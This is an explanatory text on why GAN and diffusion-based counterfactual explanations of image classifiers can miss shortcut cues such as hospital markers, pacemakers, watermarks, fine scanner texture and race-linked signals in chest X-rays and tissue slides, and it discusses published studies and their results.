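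The church generator left out large human figures completely and filled the space with plausible scenery. The parallel lines of a fence vanished in the same way. This is the most important finding for explanations, because a viewer who sees only the generated picture has no sign that anything is missing, whereas blurred or deformed figures would at least be a warning. *Implicit Embeddings via GAN Inversion for High Resolution Chest Radiographs*, by Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, reports that chest tubes and pacemakers disappear just as cleanly.

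The counts are a limited test for shortcuts because they cover only classes the segmentation network was trained to recognize, which do not include hospital markers. The distance is also based on areas, so a large object such as a bed affects it far more than a small mark can.

### Layer inversion

Object counts show that a generator draws too few people in general, but not whether it could draw the person in a given photograph. Inversion is meant to test this, but as the previous section explained, a poor reconstruction may be caused by the search. This was a serious problem for Bau and colleagues, because searching directly for a latent code works for small, five-layer generators but failed for their 15-layer Progressive GAN, even on images the GAN had made.

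Their solution was to invert only part of the generator. They split it into a few early layers, g₁ to gₙ, and a block G_f containing all the later ones:

$$G(z) = G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))) \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad R(G) \subseteq R(G_f)$$

Every image that G makes is the output of G_f for some set of values from the early layers. So if the later layers cannot produce an image from any input, neither can the whole generator. Searching over the inputs of G_f is much easier than searching over latent codes, since there are more numbers to adjust and fewer layers between them and the image.

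The search goes as follows:

1. Train an encoder one layer at a time, and use it to get a first guess at the latent code, z₀ = E(x).
2. Run z₀ through the early layers to get a starting input for G_f.
3. Adjust that input by adding small corrections after each early layer, until the output of G_f matches the photograph as closely as possible. A penalty keeps the corrections small.

On 100 generated images, this method recovered both the pixels and the intermediate values with correlations above 99%. Bora and colleagues ran the same check. The result makes the search an unlikely cause when a person disappears from the reconstruction of a real photograph.

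This is strong evidence but not proof. The test images came from the generator, and the search may be less reliable on real photographs. The penalty on corrections also limits the search to inputs to G_f near the encoder's first guess, and an input further away might produce a person.

Even if the later layers can reproduce a marker, the complete generator may be unable to, because the early layers may never produce the input that the marker requires. To show that the generator can generate a marker, one has to find a latent code that produces it.

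### Other measures of lost coverage

Layer inversion works on one photograph at a time. Two other measures estimate how much of a whole collection a generator covers, without requiring a list of object classes.

The first is recall, the share of real images that the generator could have produced. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use it together with precision, the share of generated images that look real. To estimate recall, they run 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through a network trained to classify photographs, and treat the network's responses to each image as a point in space. Around each generated point they draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it falls inside at least one sphere.

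By this measure, StyleGAN covered well under 100% of its training faces. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, although its FID for both was quite good. Classes that were harder to generate had clearly higher recall, so good image quality is not evidence of good coverage.

Recall can easily miss a small cue. A real X-ray with a marker counts as covered if a generated X-ray without one is similar enough, and similarity is measured with a network trained on everyday photographs.

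Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out another problem, this one with the definition, in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*. Precision and recall of this kind measure only whether two distributions overlap, not how much probability each puts where, so both can equal 1 for very different distributions. Suppose 30% of real X-rays have a marker and only 0.3% of generated ones do, with everything else equal. The true recall is still 100%, because the generator sometimes draws markers.

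Sykes and colleagues recommend using a whole curve of precision and recall values, which vary with the relative weight given to the two distributions. At equal weights, the value is the probability mass that the distributions share. In the marker example, this is 0.3% plus 70%, or about 70%, which clearly shows the shortage. But they also found that different methods of estimating the curve disagreed on StyleGAN2 images, and none was clearly best.

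The other measure is more relevant to explaining a classifier. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a new classifier, and tested it on real photographs. If the generated images contained everything a classifier needs, accuracy should hardly change. With images from BigGAN-deep, then among the best GANs, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 42.7%, and it was zero for four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator, reached 54.8% and scored above zero for every class, although its FID was more than three times worse.

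Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari had proposed much the same test in *How good is my GAN?* (2018). They listed mode dropping as one of several possible causes of a low score, along with unrealistic images and mixed-up classes, so a low score doesn't establish that content is missing. A high score doesn't rule it out either. If a generator draws the lungs well but erases every marker, a classifier trained on its X-rays may still score well by using the lungs. But the classifier under investigation learned from real X-rays and may be using the markers.

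### Generators trained on few images

BigGAN was trained on over a million images. Hospitals often have far fewer, particularly for rare conditions. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on face collections of different sizes. With 19,451 images, the FID (lower is better) was 18.4, and the generated faces looked much like real ones. The FID was 184 with 1,127 images and 208 with 119, and the generator failed to produce coherent faces in both cases.

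Data augmentation, which shows the discriminator altered copies of the images, helped a lot. The best-known method, ADA, lowered the FID to 16.7 for 1,127 images and 37.7 for 119. By this measure, 1,127 images with ADA gave slightly better results than 19,451 without it. But De Mitri and colleagues still saw noticeable distortions in faces from the medium collection, and mode collapse (many nearly identical images) in those from the smallest. A different augmentation method made results worse when they trained BigGAN on the 119 faces, raising the FID from 279 to 391.

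For a given cue, the number of images that contain it may matter more than the total number of images. If 1% of the patients in a collection of 20,000 X-rays have a pacemaker, the generator has only 200 examples to learn from. De Mitri and colleagues varied the size of whole collections, so their results don't show directly how well a generator learns a rare item within a large one. The calculation above suggests that the generator would often fail to learn it.

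### Truncation

Even if the generator has learned to draw the rare item, whether it appears depends on the latent codes used, and developers who want attractive samples usually avoid unusual codes.

In StyleGAN, a small network first converts z into a second latent code, w, which then controls the layers that draw the image. Truncation pulls w towards its average, w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

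Truncation has no effect at ψ = 1, while at ψ = 0 every code becomes the average and the generator always produces the same face. Lowering ψ between these values makes images more realistic but less varied. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured this trade-off for StyleGAN and found high precision and zero recall at ψ = 0, with recall rising and precision falling as they raised ψ.

Truncation affects rare content most. As an idealised example, suppose one coordinate u of the code follows a standard normal distribution, and a pacemaker appears whenever that coordinate exceeds 2. Without truncation, this happens in 2.3% of samples. Truncation multiplies u by ψ, so u has to exceed 2/ψ for the pacemaker to appear. At ψ = 0.7 that threshold is 2.86, and pacemakers appear in 0.2% of samples, about a tenth as often. An attribute with an original threshold of 1 would go from 16% to 8%, and one with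 a threshold of 0 would stay at 50%. Someone looking through 100 samples would probably see a couple of pacemakers without truncation but most likely none with it, and might conclude from the truncated samples that the generator can't produce them.

Real codes don't follow an exact bell curve, and real attributes rarely depend on one coordinate or appear all at once. StyleGAN's truncation formula only makes the attribute in the example rare, but BigGAN's truncation would make it impossible at a setting of τ = 0.7. BigGAN redraws any coordinate outside the range from −2τ to 2τ, so no coordinate could exceed 1.4.

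Ravuri and Vinyals repeated their experiment with BigGAN-deep at different truncation levels. The table also gives the Inception Score, an older measure of quality. The score is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images are spread over many classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, τ = 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 |
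| Generated, τ = 0.5 | 15.7% | 316 |
| Generated, τ = 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 |
| Generated, τ = 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 |
| Generated, τ = 2.0 | 41.0% | 50 |
| Real | 73.1% | 332 |

At the strongest truncation, the generated images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them was nearly useless. The Inception Score does not measure variety within a class, which truncation removes.

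Selecting images for quality can have a similar effect without any truncation. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ranked StyleGAN's faces by realism, the worst often contained hats, microphones or objects in front of the face, while the best had less varied backgrounds and accessories. So StyleGAN produced some difficult content, but rendered it badly. Keeping only the best images will leave such content missing rather than distorted, as Bau and colleagues found in generated images of churches.

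Truncation happens after training and doesn't change the generator's weights, so setting ψ back to 1 undoes it. It has no direct effect on a search that begins with a photograph, because that search doesn't sample random codes. It matters when people sample images to find out what a generator can produce, or when they train an encoder on generated images, as Weber and colleagues did in the first stage of their method. They didn't truncate those images, but doing so would have given the encoder fewer examples of unusual content.

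### Limits on the search itself

An explanation search can also have restrictions that resemble truncation, such as a penalty on extreme latent codes. In the marker example from the previous section, a heavy penalty nearly erased a cue that the generator could draw, and a lighter penalty brought most of it back.

The penalty is harder to remove when an encoder was trained with it. De Mitri and colleagues describe pSp, an encoder trained with a penalty on codes far from the average. Removing that penalty would mean retraining the encoder, though a user can also use its code as a first guess and optimise from there without the penalty.

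Limits on the number or size of steps restrict how far the search can move the code, without pulling it anywhere. If a search in the pacemaker example starts at u = 0 and can move at most 1.5 units, it will never reach the pacemaker, which appears at 2. Allowing more steps solves this. The stopping rule can have the same effect, because the basic search ends as soon as the score passes the target. An attribute that would have appeared a little further on stays hidden unless the target score is made more extreme.

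The choice of encoder involves a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and ease of editing. StyleGAN normally feeds the same w to every layer, but many photographs can't be reconstructed accurately that way. An extended code gives each layer its own w, up to 18 of them for the largest images, and lets each take values that never occurred in training. This produces much closer reconstructions, but Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) showed in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that they are harder to edit. For instance, when they changed such a code to rotate a car, the car's shape warped.

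Their encoder, e4e, stays close to ordinary codes. It starts with one w for all the layers and gradually learns small differences between layers, with a penalty on their size. Training also uses a discriminator to keep each w similar to the ones StyleGAN normally uses. e4e reconstructed images less faithfully than an encoder trained only for accuracy. On a standard measure of perceived difference, its error was 0.23 instead of 0.17 for faces and 0.45 instead of 0.36 for horses. But when 87 people compared edited faces from the two encoders, they chose e4e's as more realistic 86% of the time.

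In one of their examples, the accurate encoder kept a white horse's saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head. e4e lost the saddle but drew a better head, so most people would prefer its picture. That picture would be the misleading one, though, if a classifier recognised riding horses by their saddles, because the saddle would be gone before the search for a counterfactual began.

Optimising the code separately for each image involves the same trade-off. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that more optimisation steps bring the reconstruction closer to the photograph but make it less editable, perhaps because the code overfits that image.

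If e4e loses a saddle, a more accurate encoder will therefore restore it in the reconstruction, and the classifier gap will shrink. But if the search then can't remove the saddle without badly distorting the horse, the cue has changed from erased to frozen, and the explanation still won't show it.

None of these settings helps if the generator dropped the content in training. Setting ψ to 1, removing penalties and adding steps all give the search fuller access to the generator's range, but dropped content lies outside that range. Extended codes are a partial exception because they enlarge the range, sometimes enough to reproduce an object that no ordinary code would produce. However, they feed the layers combinations that never occurred in training, so there is little reason to expect a small change to the code to remove the object cleanly. Retraining the generator is the reliable way to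 let the search both reproduce and vary a cue, using either more examples of the cue or an objective that penalizes leaving it out.

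## Text markers, devices and other small marks

Printed letters, watermarks, rulers, pacemakers and chest tubes are probably the cues that GAN counterfactuals miss most often. Drawing such a mark with the right shape in the right place is much harder for a generator than detecting its presence is for a classifier.

### Easy to detect, hard to draw

A network can learn to spot a medical device quickly. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector for chest drains, tubes that let air or fluid out of the chest. After 30 minutes of training on one graphics card, it found every drain in the test images and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, note that devices are often easier to identify than the disease they accompany, and can affect a classifier's prediction more than the disease does.

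Drains are an especially likely shortcut because doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a drain is strong evidence of the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a pneumothorax classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A classifier that uses drains would likely show such a gap, though patients with drains may also differ in other ways.

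A generator that starts from a real image usually trains with a reconstruction loss, such as the average absolute difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. As with the squared error in the earlier example, erasing a small marker barely changes this loss. Erasing a white 20 by 20 pixel marker from a 256 by 256 image adds only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Making every other pixel more accurate by 1.6 of the 255 grey levels, which nobody would notice, would reduce the loss by as much. If only 5% of the training images contain the marker, leaving it out of all of them raises the average loss by just 0.0003.

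Sharp edges also favour leaving the marker out. If the generator draws the marker 20 pixels too far to the left, the loss is twice what it would be with no marker, because 400 pixels are wrongly black and another 400 are wrongly white. More generally, the value that minimises the expected absolute error at a pixel is the median of that pixel's possible values, given the latent code. Suppose the code places a marker in the corner, but so imprecisely that no pixel has more than a 40% chance of being white. The median is then black at every pixel, so drawing no marker minimises the expected loss. With squared error, the best output is the mean, which is a grey smear. A discriminator would penalise the smear but, as with the missing pacemakers in the previous section, would hardly penalise the omission.

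This problem is smaller for lungs, because if the generator slightly misplaces the edge of a lung, only a thin strip of pixels is wrong.

### A loss that keeps devices in the picture

One remedy is to write the missing objects into the training objective. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, did this for progressive exaggeration, the method whose generator takes an image and a desired classifier output. They worked with MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, and replaced the ordinary pixel loss with what they call a context-aware reconstruction loss:

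$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{S_j(x) \odot \|x - x'\|_1}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{KL}\big(O(x) \,\|\, O(x')\big)$$

Here x is the original and x' its reconstruction. S is a segmentation network that divides the X-ray into lungs, heart and background. The first term averages the error separately within each region j, so a small region counts as much as a large one. O is an object detector that draws boxes around possible devices in the original and gives the probability that each box contains one. The second term penalises differences between these probabilities and those for the same boxes in the reconstruction.

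Keeping devices must depend mostly on the detector, because a device has no region of its own. If the background covers half the image, a 20 by 20 pixel marker is still only 1.2% of the background.

To measure the effect, Singla and colleagues took real X-rays in which the detector had found a device and counted how often it also found one in the counterfactual. They call this share the foreign object preservation score.

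| Device | Ordinary pixel loss | Context-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 40% | 52% |
| Other hardware | 32% | 63% |

The new loss helped, but the detector still missed nearly half the pacemakers. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their images may lack details such as small wires, and suggest that the detector's limited ability also explains some of the misses. If the detector, which was 80% accurate, erred equally often in both directions, and every original contained a device, the new loss would have raised the true share from 33% to 53% for pacemakers and from 20% to 72% for other hardware. The same detector also supplied the training signal, so part of the gain could come from images that trigger the detector without containing a well-drawn device.

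Singla and colleagues wanted to keep devices in the counterfactuals for two reasons. A device helps a radiologist recognise the patient, so if it disappears, the counterfactual may seem to show someone else. The viewer may also wrongly conclude that the classifier changed its decision because the device was gone. A generator can lose a pacemaker whether or not the classifier uses it, and with the ordinary loss, 60% of the pacemakers went undetected in the counterfactuals.

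But the remedy creates the opposite risk. If the classifier does rely on pacemakers, a good counterfactual should remove the pacemaker, but the loss rewards keeping it. This is an inference from the form of the loss, and Singla and colleagues did not test it. The pressure is also indirect, because they apply the loss only to two reconstructions of the original. One is generated using the original's own score as the target, and the other by turning the counterfactual back into the original. In principle, the generator could remove a pacemaker from the counterfactual and restore it on the way back. Restoring it accurately, though, would require some trace of it in the counterfactual, and the simplest way to preserve that information is to leave the pacemaker in place, in which case the counterfactual would not show that the classifier relies on it.

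Singla and colleagues separately checked whether pacemakers mattered. They took 300 X-rays of patients with pacemakers whom the classifier had judged to have cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), painted over each pacemaker using the surrounding pixels, and ran the classifier again. The prediction changed by 0.03 on average, and they concluded that pacemakers don't influence this diagnosis.

This is a much better test than looking at counterfactuals, because it changes the suspected cue in a real image. However, the average is a weak summary, because it would also be 0.03 if the probability fell by 0.9 for ten patients and stayed the same for the other 290. Probabilities near 1 can also hide large effects, since a fall in the logit from 6 to 3.3 lowers the probability by only about 0.03. The test covered one device and one diagnosis, so it does not show whether the classifier used other hardware,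 or used pacemakers to detect other conditions.

### A watermark that nobody suspected

A search can also change the pixels directly, without a generator that might omit a cue. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran such a search on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They needed a classifier that resists adversarial examples, because with an ordinary one the search raises the classifier's score for the target class without any meaningful visible change to the image.

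When Boreiko and colleagues pushed pictures towards the class "granny smith", marks resembling text kept appearing. One photograph of a bell pepper acquired such marks, and the classifier's confidence that it showed a Granny Smith apple rose to 94%. Almost none of the training photographs of these apples contained ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They checked the class's 1,300 training images and found watermarks on 90, of which 53 came from the picture agency iStockphoto.

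They then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to test photographs, which made the classifier label the bell pepper a Granny Smith with 65% confidence. Across the test set, precision for the class (the share of images labelled "granny smith" that really were) fell from 61.1% to 43.8%. Precision also fell for two classifiers without the special training, from 90.3% to 53.2% for a common network and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a much more accurate one also trained on a far larger private collection.

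The second experiment matters because the search had explained only the robust classifier, which was right on 57.5% of test images, compared with 76.0% for the common network. The search only suggested that the common network might also respond to the watermark, and adding the watermark tested this directly.

The search did not require anyone to suspect the watermark beforehand. When Boreiko and colleagues used the same method to push an image of a coral reef towards "white shark", it drew grids, which they traced to the cages that protect underwater photographers. In both cases the counterfactual gave only a rough clue, and a person had to go through the training images to identify the cue.

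A GAN might well have missed this watermark. The iStockphoto mark appeared in only 4% of the training images for the class, making it about as rare as the pacemakers in the earlier example, and its thin letters are harder to draw than an apple. Boreiko and colleagues did not test this, so it is a prediction based on how GANs train.

### Removing the disease and keeping the shortcut

Most later work on markers and devices uses diffusion models. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual edit by removing the signs of disease from an X-ray and leaving the suspected shortcut in place. They then checked whether the classifier still reported the disease.

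Their diffusion model was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. To edit an image, they gave it a text description of a normal X-ray and up to two masks. One mask marked the area where the model should follow the text, and the other marked the area it had to leave unchanged.

For COVID-19, they followed the design of DeGrave and colleagues, taking all the positive images from one collection and all the negative images from another. They edited out the signs of disease inside the boxes supplied with the positive images and left everything outside them, including the markers, unchanged. This gave 2,774 images. For pneumothorax, they removed the collapsed area and kept the chest drain, which gave 628 images. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain but no pneumothorax.

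Poor editing could also make a classifier fail on edited images, so Pérez-García and colleagues tested a control classifier for each disease. The COVID-19 control was trained on positive and negative images from the same source. The pneumothorax control was trained on a different collection and had also been trained to outline the collapsed area.

| Disease | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
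|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Trained with the shortcut | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Control | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Trained with the shortcut | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Control | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first COVID-19 classifier reported the disease in 94.5% of the edited images, although the correct answer for all of them was that it was absent. Bad editing can't explain most of these errors, because the control did as well on the edited images as on the real ones. The classifier must have relied on something outside the diseased area, but not necessarily on markers, since the editing also left the contrast and framing unchanged. The marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues are better evidence on that point.

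The masks were essential. LANCE, an earlier editing method that uses text alone, altered the markers when prompted to remove COVID-19 and removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. Diffusion models can therefore entangle cues, as GANs do. The model could draw a drain, but it was trained on images in which drains and pneumothorax usually occur together.

### Asking a diffusion model to ignore the shortcut

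Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) demonstrate a frozen cue most clearly in *DeCoDEx*, although they present it as an improvement. They added a black dot to 90% of the X-rays showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and to 10% of the healthy ones, then trained a classifier on these images. It recognised 97% of effusions in images with a dot and 2.2% in images without one, so it was mostly detecting the dot.

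The first test was an ordinary counterfactual search, in which the classifier guided a diffusion model. The search made a healthy patient look sick by adding a dot. In a second experiment, with real medical devices, it made a sick patient look healthy by removing the devices. These explanations exposed the shortcut, and the search had no information about dots or devices beyond what the classifier supplied.

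Fathi and colleagues then added an artifact detector that steers the search away from changing the artifact. The average preservation score, where lower is better, fell from 0.739 to 0.058 for dots and from 0.201 to 0.068 for devices. The new counterfactuals left the dot unchanged and altered the lungs. Even so, the decision flipped for 100% of dot images, up from 90%.

Anyone who saw only these images would think the classifier was looking for fluid. A classifier can therefore depend almost entirely on something else even when the medical change is convincing and the flip rate is perfect. This also gives a more concrete reason to worry about the loss used by Singla and colleagues, since both methods use a detector to keep an object in place.

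The images don't explain the classifier's decisions, because they show what it should use rather than what it does use, but they are useful for retraining it. Adding 200 of them to the training set raised accuracy on healthy patients with a dot from 8% to 53.1%, while adding 200 ordinary counterfactuals raised it only to 16.6%.

### Taking the devices out

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) use text descriptions to remove medical devices from chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels. To edit an image, they replace a description that mentions many devices with one that mentions none. In their printed examples, wires and pacemakers disappear and the rest of the X-ray looks much the same.

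For comparison, they trained GANterfactual, the method of Mertes and colleagues, to change the decision of a classifier that detects devices. In the printed examples, the GAN failed to remove the devices properly, but its images still changed the classifier's output by 0.781 on average, not far below PRISM's 0.845. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the two methods used different classifiers and image sizes.

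The GAN also changed the images more than PRISM did, by an average of 0.091 per pixel compared with 0.031. If these values are on a scale from 0 to 1, erasing a 20 by 20 pixel marker from one of the GAN's 224 by 224 pixel images adds at most 0.008 to the average, about one eleventh of the GAN's 0.091. A viewer comparing the original with the GAN's version could easily overlook the missing marker among the other differences.

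Adding PRISM's images to the training data raised a classifier's accuracy on pleural effusion from 80% to 88%. The original classifier may have relied on devices, but the additional images could have helped for other reasons. Comparing the classifier's effusion scores for the same patient before and after removing the device would test this more directly.

### Someone has to name the cue

Editing methods can test a suspected cue well, but they are much less useful for finding one that nobody has thought of. RadEdit needs a mask, PRISM needs words and the DeCoDEx detector needs labelled examples. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that people must first study the data and the classifier by hand to predict how the classifier might fail. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) covers pacemakers, chest drains and rulers in photographs of skin lesions,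 and its method also needs human annotations of each. Its test sets contain 164 to 202 images, all of which include the cue. Cooke and colleagues list side markers and devices among known shortcuts, but their tool adds only diseases named in a prompt, so their tests leave out both shortcuts.

Even a well-known cue may lack labels. CheXpert, one of the most popular X-ray collections, does not label chest drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a detector built to supply the missing labels. This detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, much worse than the detector that trained in 30 minutes, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. Errors in such a detector carry over to any audit that relies on it.

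These limits remain in recent work. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCF, a generator that takes labelled properties of an X-ray as inputs, so a user can change one and hold the others fixed. A separate classifier judged that RadCF successfully changed the presence of a device in 72.9% of cases.

Xing and colleagues also used RadCF to test for a shortcut based on the direction of the X-ray beam, which is not a small mark. They trained ten classifiers, each on data in which the direction predicted effusion more strongly than in the last. When they changed only the direction, the share of predictions that flipped rose from 11% for the classifier without the bias to 47% for the most biased one. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten and would not have revealed the problem.

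That test was possible because the collection recorded the beam's direction. RadCF can deliberately change only labelled properties, and it cannot recover details its encoder discards. An unlabelled watermark could therefore stay fixed or disappear, much as it could with a GAN.

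## Fine textures, scanner artifacts and high-frequency noise

Some cues, unlike a watermark or a chest drain, are so faint and spread over so much of the image that a person may not see them even when told what to look for. Examples are sensor grain, the blocks left by file compression and the texture that a laboratory's methods give to a tissue slide. Classifiers can use such detail, but generators tend to reproduce it inaccurately.

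### Coarse and fine patterns

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats across an image. On a striped shirt, pinstripes have a higher frequency than broad stripes. A picture 128 pixels wide can hold at most 64 repeats across its width, because each repeat needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. Any image is a sum of stripe patterns with different widths, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each. Removing the high frequencies blurs the image, while removing the low ones leaves edges, grain and noise on an even grey background.

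High frequencies are weak in most photographs, so a generator can get them wrong with little increase in error. Suppose a scanner's grain shifts every pixel up or down by 2 of the 255 grey levels. Leaving the grain out adds 0.00006 to the average squared error, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is about a hundredth of the error added by erasing the 20 by 20 pixel marker from the earlier example. The grain could still change a classifier's score a lot, because small contributions from tens of thousands of pixels add up, as they do in an adversarial example.

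### Classifiers that use invisible detail

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split test images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and ran a trained network on each. They show eight images that the network classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part shows hardly anything.

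Eight selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. Wang and colleagues trained new networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on ordinary images. The low-frequency networks reached 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on the cut-off, and the high-frequency networks only 9% to 20%, where guessing gives 10%. The high-frequency result probably understates what the high frequencies contain, because those networks were never trained on images with their low frequencies intact. Still, a network trained normally learned the low frequencies first and the high ones later, so fine detail seems to be more a supplement than the main basis for its decisions.

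In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) devised a four-step procedure to test whether patterns too faint to notice carry real information about a class.

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a target class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, so that an already trained network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat". To a person it is simply a mislabelled dog.
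4. Train a new network on a whole collection of such images, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the slight changes were meaningless noise, the new network should do no better than guessing.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

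The last row is the more convincing test because every dog there might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible dog would misclassify ordinary dogs. The network had to learn from the faint patterns to do as well as it did.

The definition of a false negative given earlier leaves out patterns that occur in no real image. The new networks recognised ordinary photographs, so those photographs must contain patterns like the ones added in step 2. Some of what looks like adversarial noise therefore counts as a cue. A better generator would not be enough to show people such a cue, because they would see no difference between the two images. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a classifier relies on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. The alternative is to change the classifier, for instance with methods that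 deliberately smooth its gradients.

Later papers have complicated this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless regularities in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they are less useful than ordinary features because networks cannot learn good general representations from them alone. That objection is fair, but an auditor only needs to know whether a particular classifier uses them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Such a bug would not be a cue under the definition used here, so finding a faint pattern that flips a decision doesn't show that the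 classifier depends on that pattern in real images.

### Race in chest X-rays

In the best-known medical case, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was about 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients, and it stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested networks on X-rays from other hospitals.

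To find out which frequencies carried the information about race, they filtered the X-rays and trained new networks on the results. Performance stayed high after they removed so many of the low frequencies that no anatomy was recognisable and the radiologists among them could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. It also stayed high when they instead removed enough of the high frequencies to visibly blur the images.

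These experiments show what a network can learn when it has nothing else. Another of their tests comes closer to showing what a network uses when it has the whole image. When a network trained on ordinary X-rays was tested on blurred ones, its AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. The network may well have depended on fine detail, but it could also have failed because the blurred images were unlike those it was trained on.

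*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports quite different results from applying StylEx, a GAN-based explanation method, to a similar classifier that predicted whether a patient was Black. Of the three attributes StylEx produced, more conspicuous bones raised the prediction, while a larger upper lung volume and higher collarbones lowered it. An expert panel suggested that collarbone height might reflect how technicians had positioned the patient, but the effect was the opposite of what the panel expected.

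All three attributes are large and anatomical, and they may be real cues for that network. However, when Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightest pixels at 60% intensity to remove information about bone density, new networks still reached an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients on MIMIC-CXR. The images therefore still contained plenty of other information, including fine detail that none of the three attributes describes. Nobody has shown that the StylEx explanation missed a high-frequency cue, which would require filtering X-rays and running them through the same classifier. But a reader who saw only the three attributes would have no reason to suspect such a cue.

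Researchers have since looked for simpler sources of the signal. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether it lies in the overall counts of light and dark pixels rather than in anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that those counts alone are enough to identify race, and cites work that found technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, to be major contributors. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of the effect to non-biological confounders. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race prediction did not carry over well between institutions and seemed to work through other patient characteristics.

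To investigate whether diagnostic classifiers use any of this, researchers can freeze a network trained for diagnosis and train a small add-on to predict race from its internal responses. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the original study, reported an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 on average, but they used only frontal views and varied the training images at random, both of which reduce the risk of bias. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race on images from another hospital from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnostic performance barely changed (0.742 before, 0.738 after). As with the printed text in the corner of an X-ray, even the higher values show only that the information is present inside the network, not that it affects the output.

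### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Tissue slides offer clearer evidence that fine texture can affect results. A laboratory fixes the tissue, stains it with two dyes and scans it, and each step leaves traces. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection with contributions from many hospitals.

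Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from a slide, and its average AUC was 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the first network's performance. When the colours were standardised, the usual remedy for differences in staining, the AUC fell but stayed above 0.850 for every cancer and every standardisation method. In the breast cancer slides, standardising improved some simple colour statistics but did little for measures of texture, which describe how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. After every method, the hospitals still differed more in every texture measure than in any colour measure.

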